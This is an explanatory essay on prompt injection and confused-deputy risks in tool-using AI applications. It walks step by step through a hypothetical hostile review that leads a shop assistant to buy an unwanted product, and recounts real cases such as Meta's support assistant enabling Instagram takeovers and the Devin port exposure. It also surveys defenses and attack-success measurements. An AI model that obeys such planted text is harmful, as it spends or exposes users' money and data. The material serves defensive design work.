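# AI systems that trust a model while feeding it attackers' data: design flaws and redesigns

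## What does it mean to trust a model that reads an attacker's data?

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces a likely continuation. Companies build these models into email clients, web shops, recruiting software and programming tools, where they answer questions, summarise documents and increasingly carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Much of the text they read comes from people unknown to both the company and the user. Anyone can send an email, post a product review or put up a web page, and can include a sentence meant for the model rather than a human reader. Such material is untrusted data, meaning anything an attacker could have written or altered before the model reads it.

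In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (February 2024), David Brauchler of the security-testing firm NCC Group argued that a common way of building AI applications is probably unsafe. The designers guard against the stranger who writes the text, but then give that text to a model they trust. His argument depends on how the text reaches the model and how the model's answer leads to an action.

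### From text to action

Each time an application needs an answer, it sends the model one long sequence of text, cut into pieces called tokens. The model has only this sequence and what it learned in training to work from. The sequence is called the context window, and *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, likens it to a working memory. It typically holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the functions the model may use, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and any data the application has fetched. This material accumulates during the conversation, so a review fetched for the first question is normally still there at the fifth.

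A developer, a customer and an anonymous reviewer may all have written parts of the model's context window, and the model processes their words as a single stream. Applications put markers around the parts, and vendors train models to respect them. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and elsewhere, points out that nothing at the source separates trusted text from untrusted text.

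A model produces only text, so it cannot send an email or charge a card by itself. Developers work around this by giving it tools. They describe a function's name, purpose and inputs to the model, which can then respond with a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in the inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself; the application's code performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. A model in such a loop, where its outputs become actions, is an agent. For a few tools, including web search and page fetching, Anthropic's servers run the loop, and the fetched text usually reaches the model before any of it reaches the application's code.

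When the developer's own code runs the tool, that code can reject the model's request before carrying it out, but in a carelessly built application it never does.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose misbehaviour would break the system's security. It may not be trustworthy, which means that it will not misbehave. A developer can make a model trusted without deciding to, by giving it a tool that spends customers' money and running every call it makes.

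A trust boundary is the line in a design where data or requests pass between parts that the designer trusts to different degrees. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with validation checks that let data cross from the untrusted side to the trusted one. A program violates the boundary when it mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure, because programmers then lose track of which data anyone has checked. The entry dates from 2006, and its example is a web program that stores a visitor's username in its session data before checking that the visitor has logged in. A context window that holds a stranger's review beside the developer's instructions also mixes trusted and untrusted data, but the application does this deliberately, to give the model something to work on.

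Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in data rather than from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C defines prompt injection as something developers do when they join their own instructions to untrusted content, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Under this definition, the design is at fault even before an attack.

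### The claim of February 2024

Engineers plan a system's defences with a threat model, which describes what the system must protect, who might attack it (the threat actors) and how. Brauchler gave machine learning models three places in a threat model.

A single model may be an asset, a control and a threat actor at the same time. It is an asset when it holds or can reach something an attacker wants, such as a password in the developer's instructions, private records it absorbed in training, functions it can call, or the expensive processors it runs on. It is a control when the system relies on it for protection, as with a "watchdog" model that inspects another model's inputs and outputs, or a model that shuts down a factory when it judges conditions to be life-threatening. In Brauchler's view, it should also count as a threat actor, because people who can feed it data can generally influence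 what it does.

The last of these is less harsh than it sounds, because Brauchler would let the factory keep its model. He wants the engineers to add fixed checks for conditions they already know to be dangerous, and a failsafe that stops production if the model misjudges them. For applications in general, he advises designers not to give a model any asset they would not give an attacker, especially when the model handles untrusted data.

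Brauchler makes his central claim under the heading "Excessive Agency", his term for models with access to more than the user's own account allows. He writes that architectures "likely contain weaknesses in the architecture design" if their models accept attacker-controlled data and their designers do not count those models as threat actors. The claim requires both conditions. A chat program that answers only the person typing, with no tools and no view of anyone else's data, is close to the arrangement Brauchler considered best, although he expected more useful and more exposed systems to replace it. The word "likely" also matters, because he reasons from how such systems work and does not count affected products.

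Brauchler (2025) later reported in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that his team had surveyed dozens of AI applications. His slides for the accompanying talk at the Black Hat security conference open with the results of attacks: code running inside an internal cloud environment, administrators' passwords exposed through a document lookup, and control of administrators' sessions. These results show that the weaknesses exist and can be serious, but they reveal little about how common the weaknesses are, because clients who pay for an attack on their software are not a random sample.

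The public record of incidents seems to point the other way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, puts prompt injection first for the third year running, but a ranking by raw incidents would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP says teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would look the same if few criminals had tried. Brauchler's claim is compatible with either explanation because it concerns weaknesses, which can exist for years before anyone tries to exploit them.

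### Why the model looks like an ally

Competent developers leave the model off their list of potential attackers because trusting every other component works well. In ordinary software, trust passes from the developer to the application and then, to a lesser degree, to administrators and users. The developer wrote the code or chose the library, tested it and installed it, and it will apply the same rules to unexpected input in the future. Developers can therefore aim their defences at threats from outside the application. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, the sequel to Brauchler's article, calls this pattern reasonable for application code but bad for models. A model's behaviour takes shape when it processes its prompt, and nobody can easily measure in advance how it will respond to every class of input.

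The way a model plugs into a program hides the difference. Anthropic tells developers that, with tools in place, they can treat the model much like any other function in their code, with a defined format for input and output. That is true of the format, but Anthropic also says on the same page that a language model chooses which function to run based on the conversation. A stranger who has written part of the conversation can therefore influence that choice.

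NCC Group has also described how companies that miss this try to fix the model itself with guardrails (filters and instructions meant to control its behavior), even though the security of the whole system depends on how trustworthy its data is.

### One hostile review

A web shop might offer signed-in customers a chat assistant whose developer has given the model three tools: one fetches a product's public reviews, one buys a product with the customer's saved card, and one deletes the customer's account. Brauchler's 2024 article warns of a similar assistant that summarises reviews, and his slides show a "disaster application" with tools for buying and deleting. In the slides, a customer asks about the weather, and the weather service's reply contains an order for a hundred copies of a book.

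An attack on the shopping assistant could go like this:

1. Somebody who sells an expensive coffee machine posts a review of a popular kettle. The review praises the kettle, then carries on as though it were the customer speaking and asks the assistant to order the coffee machine.
2. The shop publishes the review, as it publishes everyone's.
3. The next day a signed-in customer asks whether the kettle is any good. The application places the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the question in the context window, and the model answers with a tool call for the reviews.
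4. The application's code fetches the reviews and adds them to the window, the hostile one included.
5. The code sends the window back to the model with the buying tool still on offer, ready to run whatever call comes back.
6. The model produces a call to buy the coffee machine. The code runs it under the customer's login, and the payment system sees a valid session, a saved card and a product in stock.

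The design went wrong at step 5, when the reviews entered the context window. Until then, everything in the window came from the developer, the customer or the model itself, so a purchase request could reasonably be treated as the customer's wish. Afterwards, a stranger could influence what the model did next, yet the model still had all the same permissions.

The failure came before step 6, where the model made its mistake. The model might ignore such a review on most days, but the design had already made the safety of the customer's money depend on its doing so every time. If the code had removed the model's access to the buying tool when the reviews came in, or if the shop had shown the customer its own confirmation button, the same mistake would have led to a misleading summary and no charge. PortSwigger's *Lab*, an exercise for trainee security testers, lets students try a more harmful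 version of the attack on a live model, in which a planted review leads a shop's assistant to delete the account of a customer who asks about the product.

### No bad intentions needed

In this story, the coffee machine can be sold even if the model has no goal of selling it. NCC Group compares a model to an overenthusiastic, overconfident intern. A manager gives the intern access to the firm's financial transactions and sends the intern to collect a payment from a crooked company, which persuades the intern to send it money instead. The intern is loyal to the firm throughout. Better training would make the intern harder to trick, but the firm can rule out the trick only by keeping the intern away from its accounts.

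So "threat actor" is a planning assumption, not a judgment about the model itself. Brauchler's later work derives from it the rule that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text it reads, and a design test that puts an attacker in the model's place.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same stance. It treats the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program, whose requests may be harmful and need checking from outside. The paper neither assumes nor excludes hidden flaws or bad objectives in the model, and it does not count a security violation if a check blocks a forbidden action before it runs. In the shop example, the unwanted order could come from a hostile review, a plain error or a fault left over from training, and the code that should have stopped it would not need to distinguish between these causes.

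## Why is a model only as trustworthy as its least trusted input?

When the hostile review entered the shopping assistant's context window, the developer's instructions and the customer's question were still there, and both were legitimate. Legitimate text often outweighs hostile text, but a designer cannot count on it because of how a language model computes its answer.

### One computation over everything

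A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every position in the sequence with a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum according to who wrote the text. If T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones, then a position c that helps to decide on a tool call receives

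$$h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} v_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information from position j and $\alpha_{cj}$ is its weight. Unless every untrusted position has a weight of zero, a stranger's words enter the calculation that produces the tool call.

Attention weights could depend on who wrote each token, but Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that the standard design computes them from the tokens' content, with no term for where a token came from. The markers that applications put around parts of a context window are also content, and according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a text more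 by how it sounds than by its label, so a review in a customer's voice can pass for a message from the customer.

A tool call to buy a coffee machine looks the same whether the customer's words or the reviewer's produced it. Code that receives only the call therefore has to account for the possibility that the reviewer's words may have produced it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen this confusion of commands and data before, most famously in SQL injection attacks on databases. Suppose a shop's search page builds a query in the database language SQL by pasting a visitor's text between two quotation marks: `SELECT text FROM reviews WHERE product = '...'`. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the quoted text early, and the database reads the rest of what they typed as part of the command. An attacker can use this to expose or alter the whole database.

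Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the command with an empty slot, `WHERE product = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the visitor's text to fill the slot. Because the structure is already fixed, the database can only compare the text with product names, whatever the text contains.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, group this fix with similar ones for other attacks. Engineers contained buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into a program's control state, partly by marking memory as non-executable. They contained cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code on a web page, by encoding output and restricting where scripts may come from. In each case a fixed structure worked better than trying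 to recognise malicious input. Prompt injection is hard to fix this way because natural language has no grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, as SQL's does. The same sentence, "Please order the coffee machine", can be a command from a customer or a quotation in a review. The assistant also can't treat the review as an opaque value, as a database would, because it has to understand the review to summarise it.

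Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. He argues that inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and highlighting the data all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and the damage of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also sees a reason to act quickly, because SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on SQL, and better defaults came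 only after a decade of breaches.

### A rule from 1977

NCC Group's design rule is that a model that reads from several sources deserves only as much trust as the author of the least trusted one. In its example, a prompt combines a fixed string from the developer, a user's input and public product reviews. The output is then treated as if a reviewer had written it, so for security purposes it is not trusted at all.

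The idea is much older than language models. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for MITRE, described a way to keep unreliable information from corrupting reliable information. His model assigns an integrity level to every subject (a user or program that acts) and every object (such as a file). In its strict form, a subject may not read anything below its own level, so the shopping assistant could not read reviews. A more permissive version, the low-water mark, allows the subject to read lower-level objects but lowers its level when it does. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, after subject s reads object o, the level of s becomes min(i(s), i(o)), where i is the integrity level. Another of Biba's rules, "no write up", forbids a subject to alter anything above its own level.

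Narisetty and colleagues apply both rules to agents. Reading untrusted data lowers the model, and a lowered model may not authorise an important action. If the model starts at level $L_0$ and reads texts $x_1$ to $x_n$, applying the reading rule once for each text gives

$$L(m) = \min(L_0, L(x_1), \dots, L(x_n))$$

and the writing rule allows an action a only if $L(a) \le L(m)$, where $L(a)$ is the level that the action requires. The term $L_0$ covers the model itself. A developer who downloads a model from an unknown publisher could set it low, and trusted inputs would not raise it.

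This derivation assumes only that what a subject reads may change what it writes. The Purdue University slides also describe the ring policy, which drops that assumption and lets any subject read anything and keep its level, because subjects "are trusted to process inputs correctly". A shop that leaves the buying tool available to the model after the reviews arrive has adopted the ring policy, probably without knowing it.

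### The shopping assistant with labels

Suppose the developer's text has trust level 3, the customer's has level 2 and a public review has level 1, and the model starts at level 3. Anyone may fetch public reviews, so the tool that fetches them requires only level 1. Buying a product or deleting the account requires level 2, because the customer is entitled to request either.

| What has just entered the window | Model's level | Fetch reviews | Buy or delete |
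|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 3 | allowed | allowed |
| Customer's question about the kettle | 2 | allowed | allowed |
| Public reviews | 1 | allowed | refused |
| Customer's request to buy the kettle | 1 | allowed | refused |

In the third row, the rule stops the attack even if nobody notices that a review is hostile. In the fourth, the same rule blocks an honest order. The customer now wants the kettle, but the reviews are still in the window and the minimum trust level never rises. Narisetty and colleagues allow one way to raise it, endorsement through a trusted channel such as the shop's own confirmation button.

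Ranking trust on a single scale is a simplification. Two customers of the same shop have equal rank, yet neither may spend the other's money. A more exact rule replaces each level with a set of permissions and the minimum with an intersection, so that the model may do only what every party whose text is in its context window may do. David C relays nearly the same rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's information, its privileges drop to that party's.

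The formula also depends on accurate labels. When a customer pastes a paragraph from a web page into the chat, a stranger's words enter at level 2. Narisetty and colleagues note that almost every labelling scheme assumes, for simplicity, that the user's own input is trustworthy, and that this assumption fails here.

### Measuring the separation

The argument so far concerns what a model could do. How well models in fact keep instructions apart from data is a question for experiment, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave it a definition. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They add an extra request x, the probe, first to the data and then to the instruction, and compare the answers:

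$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(g(s, x+d),\ g(s+x, d)\big)\right]$$

Here D measures how different the two answer distributions are, and the average is over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero, because it behaves the same whichever input contains the probe.

Nobody can compute this over every possible answer, so the team checked each answer for a telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge the mood of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has answered the probe. The practical score counts only the cases where the word appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the word is absent when the probe is in the data instead.

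On 9,160 such examples, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. Better models did no better. Zverev and colleagues suspect that larger models can carry out two tasks at once and therefore do both. The team then tried to improve the scores, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data. These are the averages for the seven open models, where utility is the share of probes a model carried out when they stood among the instructions:

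| | No measures | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 37.5% | 52.6% | 44.7% | 95.5% |
| Utility | 67.8% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, nearly closed the gap, but it made the models worse at following legitimate instructions. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-4 was the exception, reaching 95.3% separation and 96.6% utility with a good prompt alone. However, GPT-4 had been used to help write the test, which may have given it an advantage, and it still carried out hundreds of probes that it had been explicitly told to ignore.

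These models are now old, and the set-up was somewhat unfair to them because developers train chat models to do what a user's message asks. Their scores are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. The definition has lasted, and later researchers have used it to test a different kind of remedy.

### Building the separation into the model

A token's embedding normally carries no trace of its author, and one remedy is to add one. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "order" in a review then enters the model as a different list of numbers from "order" in a customer's request. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by typing a marker.

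After ordinary instruction training with no examples of attacks, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of comparison models that used markers and a prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text-based injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The rotation itself seems to account for the improvement, because when the team gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model carried it out almost twice as often. But the largest gain in separation, on Mistral 7B, came with a drop in utility from 45.0% to 25.3%, which the team attributes to a brittle measure. In one of the injection tests, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with the rotation than without it.

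Two designs from autumn 2026 act on attention as well. Zhang and colleagues give every token one of four origin labels and add a learned penalty when the assistant's own text attends to external content. They report near-zero attack success on four test sets, and robustness against attackers with full access to the model. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds learned gates to attention heads, the units that perform attention in parallel. Each gate controls how much its head's attention to untrusted text is reduced. A head that helps the model follow instructions can nearly ignore that text while other heads still process it. The method trains only 46,080 parameters for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

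Shilov and colleagues tested their gates with RL-Hammer, a method that trains a second model to write injections against a chosen target. They compared the gates with SecAlign, a method that trains the model itself to resist injections. The fixed injections of the same benchmark are in the first row for each model:

| Attack success rate | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
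| GPT-OSS-20B, strongest trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, strongest trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The gates are an advance, and they barely lower scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But unlike a parameterised query, they don't guarantee that data will never be treated as instructions. An attacker with access to the internals of the gated GPT-OSS still reached a 50% success rate, though this took about three times as much computation. ASIDE did badly in the same comparison because it mostly failed to produce usable tool calls, and it completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. ASIDE's original tests covered only single exchanges.

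Both newer designs also rank the model's own earlier output highly. Shilov and colleagues normally count it as trusted, and Zhang and colleagues rank it above the user's input. If the model summarizes a hostile review and later reads that summary, the summary therefore has a high rank, whereas the least-trusted-input rule would give it the reviewer's rank.

Pant and colleagues argue that training can never perfect a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The best possible guess is wrong with probability

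$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. In an ordinary model the raw embeddings must overlap, because "the" has the same embedding everywhere. The team adds that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding the same content, and concludes that nobody can guarantee decisions on tool use that depend only on what the untrusted text means.

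The proof is limited because Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the representations of instructions and data overlap in the deeper layers, where the model makes its decisions. ASIDE removes the overlap from the embeddings, where a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy. That does not restore the guarantee, because a model may still follow a sentence even if the model's representations reveal who wrote it. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce separation by construction, through separate encoders, a hard rule that blocks attention, or a policy check outside the model. Learned gates do not qualify, because they reduce the influence of untrusted text without cutting it off from the computation that chooses the tool call.

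### Why design for the worst case

The gated Llama carried out at most 1% of a trained attacker's goals. Once it has read a review, the least-trusted-input rule gives it the same trust level as a model that obeys every review. This looks wasteful, and it is wrong as a description of how the two models behave.

Designers still use the rule because an attacker chooses the input. A separation score is an average over probes written in advance, but an attacker needs only one text that works. The undefended GPT-OSS resisted every fixed injection, which would have given a developer no warning that it would fail almost every time once someone trained an attacker against it.

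The number of successful attacks also grows with the number of customers. If a hostile review succeeds once in a thousand readings, and ten thousand customers ask about the kettle, the shop should expect about ten orders for coffee machines that customers didn't want. It would be odd to accept that failure rate from a payment system, even though it would be excellent for a model.

The shop may also change its model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires a security argument to hold across models. A model's own robustness can contribute to that argument but can't be its only basis. A developer who has measured one model's resistance must measure again after every update, unless they have withdrawn the buying tool and the code that withdraws it still works.

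The rule does not measure how often attacks succeed. Narisetty and colleagues say that defences inside the model offer no structural guarantee, which does not mean that they always fail. The rule ranks any two models for the same assistant equally, so someone choosing between them needs attack tests like those Shilov and colleagues ran.

The trust level of a model's least trusted input sets an upper limit on how far its output can be trusted. The output can still be wrong even when every input is trusted: an assistant that has read only the developer's instructions and the customer's request might order ten kettles when the customer asked for one.

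## How can an attacker's text use powers the attacker does not have?

The stranger who reviewed the kettle has no access to the customer's saved card, but the model that reads the review does, through the buying tool. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term older than language models. Such a program has legitimate powers, and somebody leads it to use them for a person who lacks them.

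### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used, in a file called STAT in its own directory. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

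A customer who had learned the name BILL gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found the license and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to want output there. Its programmers could not have excluded its own directory by name, because the directory did not yet have that name when they wrote the code. If they had excluded only BILL, the other sensitive files would have stayed exposed, and they would have had to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when they wrote it, but became wrong when the engineers later granted the license for an unrelated purpose.

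The compiler had authority from the customer who ran it, to write that customer's files, and from Tymshare, through the license. Debugging output should have used only the customer's authority, but a write request contained just a file name, so the operating system allowed it if either authority was enough. Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats" between the two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some needed authority over things other than files.

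Hardy preferred capabilities, by which he meant references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name, and a customer without a capability for BILL could not give the compiler one.

### From the compiler to the agent

Each part of the story has a counterpart in the web shop:

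| Tymshare | The web shop |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model, with the code that runs its tool calls |
| The customer who typed a file name | Anyone whose text is in the context window, including the reviewer |
| The file name | The inputs of the tool call, such as the product to buy |
| The home files license | The customer's login and saved card |
| Writing to STAT | Buying the kettle the customer asked for |
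| Writing over BILL | Buying the coffee machine |
| The operating system, which checked the license | The payment system, which checks the login |

In both columns, the last component to check the request looked at the deputy's authority and not at who had chosen the target.

The agent is a harder case than the compiler because text in a context window can influence any input of any tool call, as well as the choice of tool. The compiler's customer controlled only one input, and a programmer reading the code could see where it went. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes another difference. In the classic problem, it is unclear which party the deputy is serving. When an agent browses the web, it may be clear which party it serves but unclear what that party wanted, because the agent cannot reliably tell a user's request to fetch a page from instructions on the page.

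Reading can also be dangerous for an agent in a way it was not for Tymshare's compiler, since nothing in the statistics file could change what the compiler did next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an email inbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

Hardy's remedy therefore only partly applies. If the shop gave the assistant a capability to buy only one kettle, no review could make it buy a coffee machine instead. But an assistant that may buy anything in the catalogue in effect holds a capability for every product, and the model chooses among them after reading the review.

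### Two ways to borrow power

An attacker can borrow an agent's powers by using the agent directly, or by planting text for somebody else's agent to read. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat these as different attacks. They write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (u, t) is in R if user u may access resource t. A user exploits the agent's wider permissions when

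$$(u, t) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (a, t) \in R$$

where a is the agent. In their example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, does so. The employee has logged in properly and need not hide anything.

When a third party plants the text, the user is the victim. For this case, Siu and colleagues require that the agent follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. The second condition matters because many instructions from unauthenticated sources are harmless. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey the line about the oven temperature.

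Siu and colleagues reserve the name "confused deputy" for the employee's trick and call the planted text indirect prompt injection. Other writers use the older name for both, which fits Hardy's description, since in each case someone uses authority they do not have. But the two need different fixes. If the agent had only the employee's permissions, the database would refuse the salary request. Limiting an agent to the customer's permissions would not protect the shop's customer, who is allowed to buy a coffee machine. The reviewer is using the customer's own authority, so the shop needs a way to tell which purchases the customer wanted.

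### Running the model under the wrong identity

A developer can connect a model to a company's systems through a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. This is convenient because one account serves every user. Brauchler gives the example of a model that compares financial records and can read several users' data at once, although the ordinary interface blocks such access. Each user's records then stay private only if the model shows them to the right people.

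Surapani and colleagues explain the mistake as a confusion between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. The database can authenticate the service account without identifying the user behind a request.

In spring 2026, a missing check of this kind let attackers take over Instagram accounts. Instagram's owner, Meta, had an AI support assistant that helped people recover their accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video released by hackers showed an attacker requesting a password reset for somebody else's account, opening a chat with the assistant and asking it to link a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker could use to reset the password. Hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*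 list 20,225 people affected, and Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the exposure from 17 April to 31 May.

Gizmodo quotes Meta as saying that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path left the email address unverified. That description would fit many confused deputies. The assistant could start a reset, and no other code compared the new address with the one on file. The Decoder reports that Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the manipulated reset links and made affected users choose new passwords.

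The usual fix is to attach the user's identity to every request the model makes, so that the database applies the same rules as if the user had asked directly. Brauchler recommends limiting a model to the end user's access rights and treating every internal function it can call as if it were public. Account recovery needs a different fix because a locked-out user has no session to pass on, so Meta's code had to check the address itself.

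The same mistake can occur between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks another agent that has it. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction.

Even an agent with only its user's permissions can give an attacker too much power. Microsoft (June 2026) reported a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a prototype tool for building agents. A local service in the software could start programs on the developer's computer, and it accepted only connections that appeared to come from that computer. This blocked hostile websites in the developer's ordinary browser. But an agent's browser also ran on the computer, and a script on any page it opened could make the service run a command with the developer's permissions. The service required no login, even when the developer had turned on logins for the rest of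 the application.

Microsoft's researchers used the flaw to open a calculator on a test machine. The flaw affected only people who had built the program from its development code, because the maintainers fixed it before any packaged release. The trust boundary was wrongly set at the edge of the computer, so the service trusted everything inside it, including a stranger's page that the agent had loaded. Microsoft advises developers to require a login for local services and to run a browsing agent under a separate user account, or in a container or virtual machine.

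This advice is compatible with the advice to use the user's identity, because the user's permissions are the upper limit on what the agent may do for that user, and the agent should usually have far fewer. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why agents make this difficult. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language and may turn out to need more permissions halfway through.

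Granting an agent every permission it might ever need is easy, but it is risky even without an attacker. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that has permission to read a user's medical records. When the user asks only for some recipes, the assistant looks through the records for dietary restrictions, although the task does not require it.

### Treating a tool as permission to use it

A shop may have good reason to give its support agent a refund tool. It does not follow that the agent may refund any amount to any account. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the choice of available tools "capability gating" and the decision about one particular request "per-call authorization". (His "capability" means a tool on the menu, not the kind of reference that Hardy proposed.)

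The coding agent Devin had a tool that could make any network port on its machine reachable from the internet, so that developers could test their work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack in which a web page led Devin to start a server offering its entire file system and then open that server's port to the public. The paper suggests restricting the tool to a safe range of ports, and making that range impossible to change from inside the agent's environment.

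Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that handles communication between the model and its tools. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He asked only whether, after the model produces a tool call and before the call takes effect, fixed code checks the actual values in the call and refuses any it cannot approve.

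None of the three did this by default:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, in common cases check that its inputs have the right form, and run it. A developer can add a step for human approval.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and runs it with the model's inputs. It asks a person only if the tool's author has written that step.
- Stripe's toolkit limits which kinds of action are available, and the account key can limit them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and other payment details. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine what Stripe's own servers may check afterwards.

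Checking a tool call's format cannot establish that the call is authorised, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's. To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a ready-made tool call of the kind a manipulated model might produce. The call redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code executed it on a mock payment system, while ScopeGate, a policy check he wrote, refused the same call.

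He does not call any of this a vulnerability in the frameworks. Their documented designs leave the check to the integrator, the developer who builds an application with them. That arrangement is defensible because LangChain's makers cannot know which accounts a merchant normally pays, and an integrator who adds the missing check is safe from this error. The audit covers only source code, so it cannot show how many working applications lack the check.

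The default still matters, because a developer who never thinks about authorisation gets none, and the application works normally until somebody attacks it. A framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer had supplied a rule for it, even a permissive one. In David C's history of SQL injection, better defaults arrived after a decade of breaches, which is a reason not to rely on every integrator to remember authorisation.

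The harm from a missing check depends partly on how often models attempt unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which hostile text presented the forbidden action as a step needed to finish the user's task. The mean rate of attempted unauthorised calls was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These rates don't measure breaches, since the tests ran in a sealed environment with fake secrets, and a working policy check could have stopped the calls.

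Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, although some other flagships did badly. There is no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. Mellafe Zuvic chose models for the cheaper group because their price suits high-volume work, but he does not know which models companies use for it.

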